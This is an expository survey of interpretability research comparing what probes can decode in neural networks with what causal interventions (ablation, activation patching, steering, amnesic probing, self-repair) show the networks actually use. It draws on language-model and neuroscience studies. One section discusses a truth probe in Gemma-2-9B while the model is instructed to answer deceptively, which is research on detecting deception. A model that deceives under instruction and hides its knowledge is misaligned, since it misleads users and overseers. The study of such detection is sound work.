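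Language models often show the opposite pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* cites studies in which probes recovered the correct answer while the model gave a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied this with a simple memory task. A prompt assigns one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, adds filler text, and asks for the value of KEY1. The filler repeats the wrong word 12 times. In a harder version, the prompt assigns three values to the same key and asks for the first.

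They trained linear probes to predict the correct word from Qwen2.5-3B's activation at the position where it answers. The table shows how often the probes were right on test prompts where the model answered with a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates.

| Task and length of filler | Model's accuracy on all prompts | Probe on errors, middle layer | Probe on errors, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
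| Two keys, 256 tokens | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
| Two keys, 512 tokens | 0.0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| One key with three values, 256 tokens | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| One key with three values, 512 tokens | 0.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

Karim and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 2%, since there are about 50 candidates. But the correct word appears in the prompt, so a probe that detected both assigned words and could not tell which one belonged to KEY1 would be right about 50% of the time, or 33% with three values. Only the 73.9% is clearly above this stricter level, which shows that the final activation distinguishes the correct word from its competitor even when the model names the competitor. The paper includes no baseline that uses only the input, and a short program that looked up the word after "KEY1 =" would always be right. The probe's success is therefore evidence that the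 network moved the word to where it was needed, but not that it worked anything out.

The result doesn't establish that the correct word is present but not used, as Karim and colleagues describe it, because the network may use the word even when something else outweighs it. Suppose a network answers with the sign of r + b, where r is the correct answer, +1 or −1, and b is a bias that is zero on half the trials and randomly +2 or −2 on the rest. The network is right on 75% of trials. A probe on r finds the correct answer on every trial the network gets wrong, yet the network gives r the same weight on every trial, and removing r would reduce its accuracy to 50%.

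Other results are compatible with such a competition. When Karim and colleagues patched in late attention outputs from prompts with random filler, the correct word regained part of its lost margin in three models. Patching the output of the last MLP usually reduced the margin further. With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. This fix is useful, but it does not show what the model had been doing with the word it already had, because it changes the input.

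### Causal questions

Ding and Zhang report a similar gap for causal questions. They used 80 questions with stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a linear probe predicted the answer that the story supports with at least 96.9% accuracy, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35–52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang trained the probe on stories that agree with common sense, so it could not have succeeded by learning common-sense answers.

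They conclude that the models encode the right causal direction but fall back on common sense when they answer. The second claim does not fit the scores well. A model that always followed common sense would get every one of these questions wrong, but most of the models were right about half the time. Two of them answered "yes" to every question. The version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning scored 49% on these stories and only 54% on stories that agree with common sense, so its yes-or-no answers seem to have depended little on either the story or common sense.

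There is also a problem with the probe. Each question has a counterpart that reverses cause and effect, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the format of the question. They therefore rely more on six sets of controlled items, which separate direct causation from a common cause and from mere correlation. For Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model were both right on all of these items, so they show no gap between what the probe can read and what the model answers. Ding and Zhang do report a gap on a smaller set of items that varied the causal wording. The evidence that a probe can read causal direction therefore comes largely from different questions than the evidence that the model fails to express it.

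Changing the form of the answer gives more convincing evidence and needs no probe. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26% on questions of the form "Did c cause e?", but 99% when it had to choose between "c → e" and "e → c", labelled A and B. The model can evidently use the causal direction for one kind of answer but fail to use it properly for another.

Ding and Zhang's interventions also suggest that a model can use information that is "encoded but not expressed". They compared Qwen2.5-7B's answer probabilities on 30 pairs of prompts with opposite causal directions. Removing the activation direction that distinguished such pairs eliminated 96% of the difference in the probabilities, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But changing only the component along that direction did not reliably change the answers. Replacing the whole activation at layer 27 of 28 with one from a matched common-sense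 item corrected 57% of the model's errors, but an activation that late may already contain the other item's answer.

### Intersection information

Error trials are more informative when the researcher also considers which stimulus the neural activity indicates on each trial. Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, propose a measure called intersection information. Its simplest version is the probability that, on a single trial, a decoder correctly identifies the stimulus from a neural feature and the animal also chooses correctly. The feature might be a neuron's spike count or the timing of its spikes.

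| | Choice correct | Choice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus decoded correctly | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Stimulus decoded incorrectly | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The intersection information is 70%, meaning that the decoder and the animal are both correct on 70% of trials. If their errors were unrelated, both would be correct on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of trials, so the intersection information is 10 percentage points above chance. The animal is correct on 87.5% of trials when the decoder is correct and on 25% when the decoder is wrong.

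The measure can reveal that a feature carries information about both the stimulus and the choice, but that its stimulus information does not affect the choice. In one of Panzeri and colleagues' examples, two neurons both fire earlier for a green light than for a blue one, so the sum of their spike times indicates the colour. The circuit that reads them has no signal for when the light came on, so it can use only the difference between the two times. This difference affects the choice but is unrelated to the colour. The pair would pass separate tests for stimulus and choice information, but its intersection information is at chance.

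Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, define a version in bits that doesn't depend on a particular decoder. Let S be the stimulus, R the neural response and C the choice. The information about C that S and R share is

SI(C: {S; R}) = max over q of [I_q(S; R) − I_q(S; R | C)],

where I is mutual information and q ranges over all joint distributions that keep the observed relationship between S and C and between R and C. Intersection information is then

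II = min[SI(C: {S; R}), SI(S: {R; C})].

Taking the smaller of the two terms ensures that II is zero if the response is independent of the stimulus. II also never exceeds the information that any two of the three variables carry about each other.

Pica and colleagues measured intersection information in 299 neurons in the touch cortex of rats that distinguished textures with their whiskers. Spike timing and firing rate carried about the same amount of information about the texture (0.0090 and 0.0085 bits), but intersection information was 0.007 bits for timing and 0.003 bits for rate. The rats therefore seem to make more use of timing. In mice that located sounds, about 73% of the stimulus information in the posterior parietal cortex was intersection information, compared with 24% in the auditory cortex.

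Neither version proves that the brain uses a feature. In the toy network, let S be the shape and C the output. Unit B carries 0.53 bits about shape because colour usually goes with shape, and the output always matches the shape. The formula therefore gives B an intersection information of 0.53 bits, although B has no connection to the output. In the simpler version, the score equals its chance level for both A (100%) and B (90%) because the network never makes a mistake, so the measure cannot show that the network uses A. Pica and colleagues accept that their measure cannot distinguish a feature that transmits information from one that merely correlates with it.

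Zero intersection information is also inconclusive, because a feature that has none can still improve performance when used in combination with another. In the example by Haufe and colleagues, the noise channel carries no information about the signal, so its intersection information is zero. Yet a system that subtracts it from the other channel performs much better than one that ignores it. Pica and colleagues' claim that a feature with no intersection information cannot contribute to performance is therefore too strong when features are used in combination.

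A researcher could calculate intersection information for a language model by taking the correct answer as S, a probe's score as R and the model's answer as C. The probe's score would only need sorting into a few bins, and software such as *MINT*, a toolbox for neural recordings, already does the calculation. Using whole activations as R would be much harder. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022), which uses related mathematics, had to restrict activations to a limited set of values and simplify the calculation further for moderately large networks.

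Differences between prompts would still be a problem. Suppose a probe and a model are each right on 90% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones, and their errors are unrelated within each group. With equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, both are right 53% of the time, which is above the chance level of 49% only because the prompts differ in difficulty.

Panzeri and colleagues therefore use intersection information to choose which features to test. To test a feature, the experimenter must set it to a chosen value, independently of everything that normally varies with it. If the choice still depends on the feature, the feature must be affecting the choice.

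## What do interventions on a language model establish?

A probe's score measures how a language model's activations relate to a property or an answer. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations while the model runs and observe the output. They can remove part of an activation, replace it or add to it, and each intervention tests something different.

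### Removing, replacing and adding

Ablation tests whether the model needs something. If v is a direction of length 1, the researcher removes the activation's component along it:

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

A common variant, resample ablation, instead sets the component to the value it has on an unrelated input.

Activation patching tests whether a particular content transfers from one run to another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher copies an activation from the first run into the second. If the model now answers "Paris", the activation carried something that helps determine the city. This is more informative than an ablation that makes "Rome" less likely, because many kinds of damage could do that, but few would produce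 "Paris". To transfer only one direction from prompt A to prompt B, the researcher computes

h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

Steering adds αv to the activation to test whether moving it along the direction v is enough to change the output. A change in output does not show that the model normally relies on v. In the version of the toy network whose output is the sign of A + 0.5B, removing B changes no answers. But adding 4 to B raises the total by 2, and the network then answers "square" for every item. Steering changes the answers here only because it gives B a value that no real item produces.

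### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, an early method for checking probes by intervention. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's final activations, removed the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until the classifier beat always guessing the most common label by no more than one percentage point. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's final word-prediction step and counted how often it gave the right word. With nothing removed, it was right 94% of the time.

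| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
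| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Removing parts of speech did far more damage than removing the same number of random directions. The result for grammatical dependencies is weak evidence that BERT uses them, because removing them left only 30 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing random directions instead was almost as harmful. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, as in its original training, accuracy fell to 4.7% with either kind of removal, so that comparison gives no evidence that BERT uses dependencies.

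Removing a property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered almost completely for the 45 parts of speech, but only to 74% for dependencies, so removing dependencies must have removed other information too. Recovery does not prove that the original model used the labels, because retraining may teach the last step to use them in a new way.

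Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much harm removing the property did (0.085). With so few properties, however, a correlation would have had to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The finding about phrase boundaries is also limited to BERT's last step. BERT may have used them in an earlier layer, and removing them did lower accuracy by about a percentage point when the predicted word was hidden.

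### A network that counts

*Amnesic Probing* found information that was easy to decode but apparently unused. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* reports both this mismatch and the reverse, information that was used but hard to decode, in a 12-layer vision transformer that counts the black shapes in an image. The network divides the image into squares, each with its own token, and produces its answer from a separate "CLS" token. The researchers ran the network on an image with two shapes, A and B, and on a copy without B, then patched tokens from one run into the other.

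| Layers | Can a probe decode the count from a shape's token? | Does patching a shape's token change the answer? | Can a probe decode the count from the CLS token? | Does patching the CLS token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Poorly | Yes, if it adds or removes a shape | Poorly | No |
| Middle | Weakly | Yes, even for a shape in both images | Yes, over 90% | No |
| Final | Yes, over 90% | No | Yes, over 90% | Yes |

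In the middle layers, copying A's token from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although both images contained A. The token evidently carried information about the rest of the image.

The probe's weak score does not contradict this, because the probe was held to a stricter standard. It was scored on predicting the exact count out of ten from a single token, while the patch only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. In another example, patching in a token from an image with three shapes raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The middle-layer tokens therefore seem to carry a rough signal about the count.

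In the final layers, the shapes' tokens contain the count but can have little effect on the answer. After the last attention step they can have none, because the network reads its answer from the CLS token alone. The result for the CLS token in the middle layers is harder to interpret. The shapes' tokens probably keep sending it information in later layers, which could overwrite the patched values. The count in the CLS token might therefore contribute to the answer in a normal run even though patching it has no effect.

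### A network that matches brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on strings such as "([{}])". To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Attention in the second layer does this, placing about 98% of its weight on that bracket.

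When the researchers blocked this attention link, accuracy on distant pairs of brackets fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4 points. They also trained probes for two other properties, nesting depth and the distance between brackets in the string's tree structure. Removing the directions that the depth probe used did not change accuracy, and neither did removing the two main directions of the distance probe. Removing two random directions reduced accuracy by 20 points on average.

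The evidence is mixed for Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that depth and distance are decodable but not needed for the prediction. The distance probe was poor, with a correlation of 0.35 between predicted and true distances and larger errors than always guessing the average. The researchers also trained the probes on activations from the last layer, after the network has looked up the open bracket, so removing information there cannot show whether the look-up relied on it.

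Another of their experiments suggests that it did. When they removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, the vectors from which the network calculates attention, the weight on the right bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. They report no comparison with random directions for this test, so general damage to the network may have caused part of the drop. But the experiment shows why a researcher has to intervene before the step that might use the information.

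The same intervention can also give different results in networks that do the same task equally well. The researchers trained four copies of a network to match verbs to their subjects. In three of them, blocking the second-layer link between verb and subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth partly used the first layer instead, so the researchers had to block the link in both layers.

### Does information become readable before it becomes causal?

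Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied how probes and steering develop during training. The study covers six Pythia language models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in their training. At each point, Xun trained a probe to predict a target property and then steered the model along the probe's weights. The measure of success was

z = (e − μ)/σ,

where e is the average change in the model's preference for the right answer, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes produced by random directions of the same length.

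The probes were almost perfect after only 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. Steering had no detectable effect (z between −2 and 2) in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. Chance alone would put about two combinations outside this range. Of the other five, steering significantly reduced the preference for the right answer in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and increased it in one, but that increase had disappeared by the next point in training.

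These results show that a probe can read information from a model even when the probe's direction isn't useful for steering. They don't show that causal influence develops later than readability, because no model could be steered reliably even by the end of training. Xun's two preset hypotheses about when control emerges both had indeterminate results. A replication in two OLMo-2 models found the same pattern, but Xun rates it as weak.

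The failure to steer also has several possible explanations. The largest effect changed the odds of the right answer by less than 2%, which is below the measurement noise for the two largest models. Steering too weakly is a less likely explanation, because Xun tried several strengths and found no improvement. The direction may have been a poor choice. Haufe and colleagues showed for brain recordings that a decoder's weights partly serve to cancel noise, so moving an activation along them is different from changing the property being decoded. A probe that is nearly perfect so early in training may also be detecting mostly something simple in the prompt.

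### The features behind a truth probe

A probe's direction can matter as a whole even if many of its parts do not. *Decodability is Not Causality* examines this for a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers instructed the model to answer deceptively, and it judged each statement "True" or "False". They divided the activation into sparse autoencoder features and made two rankings of them. One used |w·dᵢ|, the alignment between the probe's weights w and the feature's direction dᵢ. The other used the average size of ∂m/∂fᵢ, where fᵢ is the feature's activity and m is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False".

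The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. To test which of them mattered, the researchers subtracted chosen features from the activation:

h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ.

They interpreted a change only if the model still answered "True" or "False", which it always did. Removing 54 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 27% of answers, while removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%. The next table gives averages over five repetitions, with 16 features in every set.

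| What the researchers removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | not reported |
| Features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

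The probe direction clearly affects the answer, so the probe reads information the model uses. The problem is using alignment to decide which features matter. Ranking features by gradients worked no better. Both rankings can favour a feature that is rarely active, and subtracting a feature changes nothing when it is inactive. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports a similar result for four image networks, where selectivity combined with average activity predicted the damage from ablation better than selectivity alone.

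The contrast between 27% and 6% is the most favourable in the study. When the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. As more shared features were added, the effect peaked at 31% with 96 features and fell to 10% with 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer the other way. All these results come from one layer of one model on one task.

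### Incomplete and unselective edits

An intervention can mislead if it leaves some of the targeted information in place or changes other information. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure both problems in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* using "validation probes", which they train separately from the probes that guide the intervention.

Completeness measures how fully an edit changes the target property. After a perfect removal, a validation probe should give each of the property's k possible values the same probability, so

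completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] × δ,

where δ is the distance between the probe's actual probabilities and equal ones. Suppose the probe still gives 83% to "singular" and 17% to "plural". Then δ is 0.33, and completeness is only 0.34. If the edit is meant to change "singular" to "plural", completeness is simply the probability that the probe gives to "plural". Selectivity is 1 if the probabilities for another property stay the same, and 0 if they change as much as possible. (Hewitt and Liang's "selectivity" is a different measure.) Reliability combines completeness c and selectivity s as 2cs/(c + s).

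Canby and colleagues applied these measures to BERT, using the grammatical number (singular or plural) of a sentence's subject as the target and that of another noun as the property to preserve. The table shows last-layer results for four of the six methods they compared.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, the method in amnesic probing | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
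| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Replacement, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replacement, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Incomplete removal can make information look unused when the model does use it. An unselective edit can make unused information look used, because the edit also changes other information that may affect the output. AlterRep was the most reliable method in the last three layers, while nonlinear methods were more reliable in the first nine. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. The paper's own method has perfect completeness and is more reliable than the alternatives on all but one set of sentences.

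The low scores for removal may be partly due to how they were measured. INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, yet their scores differ widely. Every subject in an English sentence is either singular or plural, so the validation probe was never trained on anything like an activation with number removed, and its output for one may mean little. High scores are also limited evidence, since they show only that an edit changed what probes can decode. In the toy network, for example, a perfect edit of colour in unit B would not change any of the network's answers.

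### Activations that no input produces

The network may also respond unpredictably to unfamiliar activations. In the toy network, half the items are squares, so unit A's average value is 0. Setting A to its average gives it a value it never has on a real item. Resample ablation avoids this for a single unit, but can still combine values that never occur together.

Patching along one direction can create such a combination and still produce exactly the output that the researcher expects. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units:

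h = (x, 0, x), with output y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The third unit carries the signal. The first has no connection to the output, and the second is "dormant", meaning that it can affect the output but is zero on every input. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch from 5 into 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not involve the third unit. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference in the unconnected unit has activated the dormant one through the patch. A researcher who saw only the output might think that this direction normally carries the signal.

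They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". They measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, so a value above 100% means that the preference reversed.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | After dropping the part that cannot affect the output |
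|---|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% | not applicable |
| One direction in that layer | 47% | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 141% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction within it almost halved the model's preference for that answer. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream easily passed the same test, so the problem doesn't affect every patch.

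Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that correct directions can fail the test. They apply it to the third unit of the small network, which carries the signal. After they drop the part of its direction that cannot affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, because they leave the remaining direction at less than full length. At full length the patch gives 5, but the misleading direction also gives 5 under the same test. At the reduced length, the misleading direction gives 2.6, so it appears better than the correct one. The test therefore cannot identify the correct direction in this network at either length.

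Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching the direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a model often combines several components, so a component that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The two groups also disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word, since Wu and colleagues see such effects as facts about how networks distribute information. In either case, the small network never produces the activation (3, 2, 1) without intervention, so comparing patched activations with ordinary ones is a useful check.

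### Self-repair

Even a clean ablation can underestimate a component, because later parts of the model may compensate. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they silence a brain area. In language models, researchers call it self-repair and can measure it, because each component's output is a separate term in the residual stream. A component's direct effect is the amount that this term adds to the logit of the right token. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

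self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in direct effect).

Suppose the model scores the right answer 3 units above the wrong one, with 2 units coming from component P and 1 from the rest of the model. A backup component, Q, is inactive in normal runs but adds 1.5 units when P is missing.

| Components removed | Preference for the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| P | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 0.5 |
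| Q | 3 | 0 |
| P and Q | 1 | 2 |

Removing P lowers the preference by only 0.5, although P contributes 2 in a normal run. The self-repair is therefore −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. The model can do almost as well without P, even though P supplies most of the preference in a normal run. Someone who removed one component at a time would find losses totaling 0.5 and miss most of what P and Q do together.

Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads, the units within an attention step, from several families of models. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

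Some of the repair needs no backup component. Before it calculates the logits, a model divides the final activation by a number S that is proportional to the activation's length. Removing a head often shortens the activation, which reduces the divisor to S′ and enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Rescaling also makes the choice of ablation important, since setting a head's output to zero can change the activation's length considerably.

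Other repair comes from specific components. In the task with Mary and John, three "name mover" heads copy the right name to GPT-2 Small's output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) finds that when researchers remove all three, two later heads account for 39% of the repair. These two heads normally make the name less likely. Without the name movers, they attend to the name less and so suppress it less. This restores part of the answer, but the two heads don't take over the copying.

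### Causal relevance and causal role

Even a reliable intervention may establish only that a component affects the model's behaviour, which Hu and colleagues call causal relevance, and leave open its causal role, meaning the operation it performs. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that in many studies researchers find a neuron or circuit that affects the behaviour and treat its location as an explanation, without specifying what it does.

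Combining interventions can help distinguish between a component's possible roles. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a delay. Neurons in the motor cortex of both hemispheres held the plan. When researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the right pattern once the silencing ended. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the delay ended. Evidently, each hemisphere could hold the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one would not have shown.

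The direction of an effect is also informative. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing the features that mattered to both the probe and the model lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33%. If these features made the model follow its instruction to deceive, removing them should have raised its accuracy. The removal changed 86 of the model's 710 "True" answers to "False" (12%), but only 4 of its 90 "False" answers to "True" (4%). The features therefore seem to supply evidence that a statement is true, which the model uses even when instructed to deceive.
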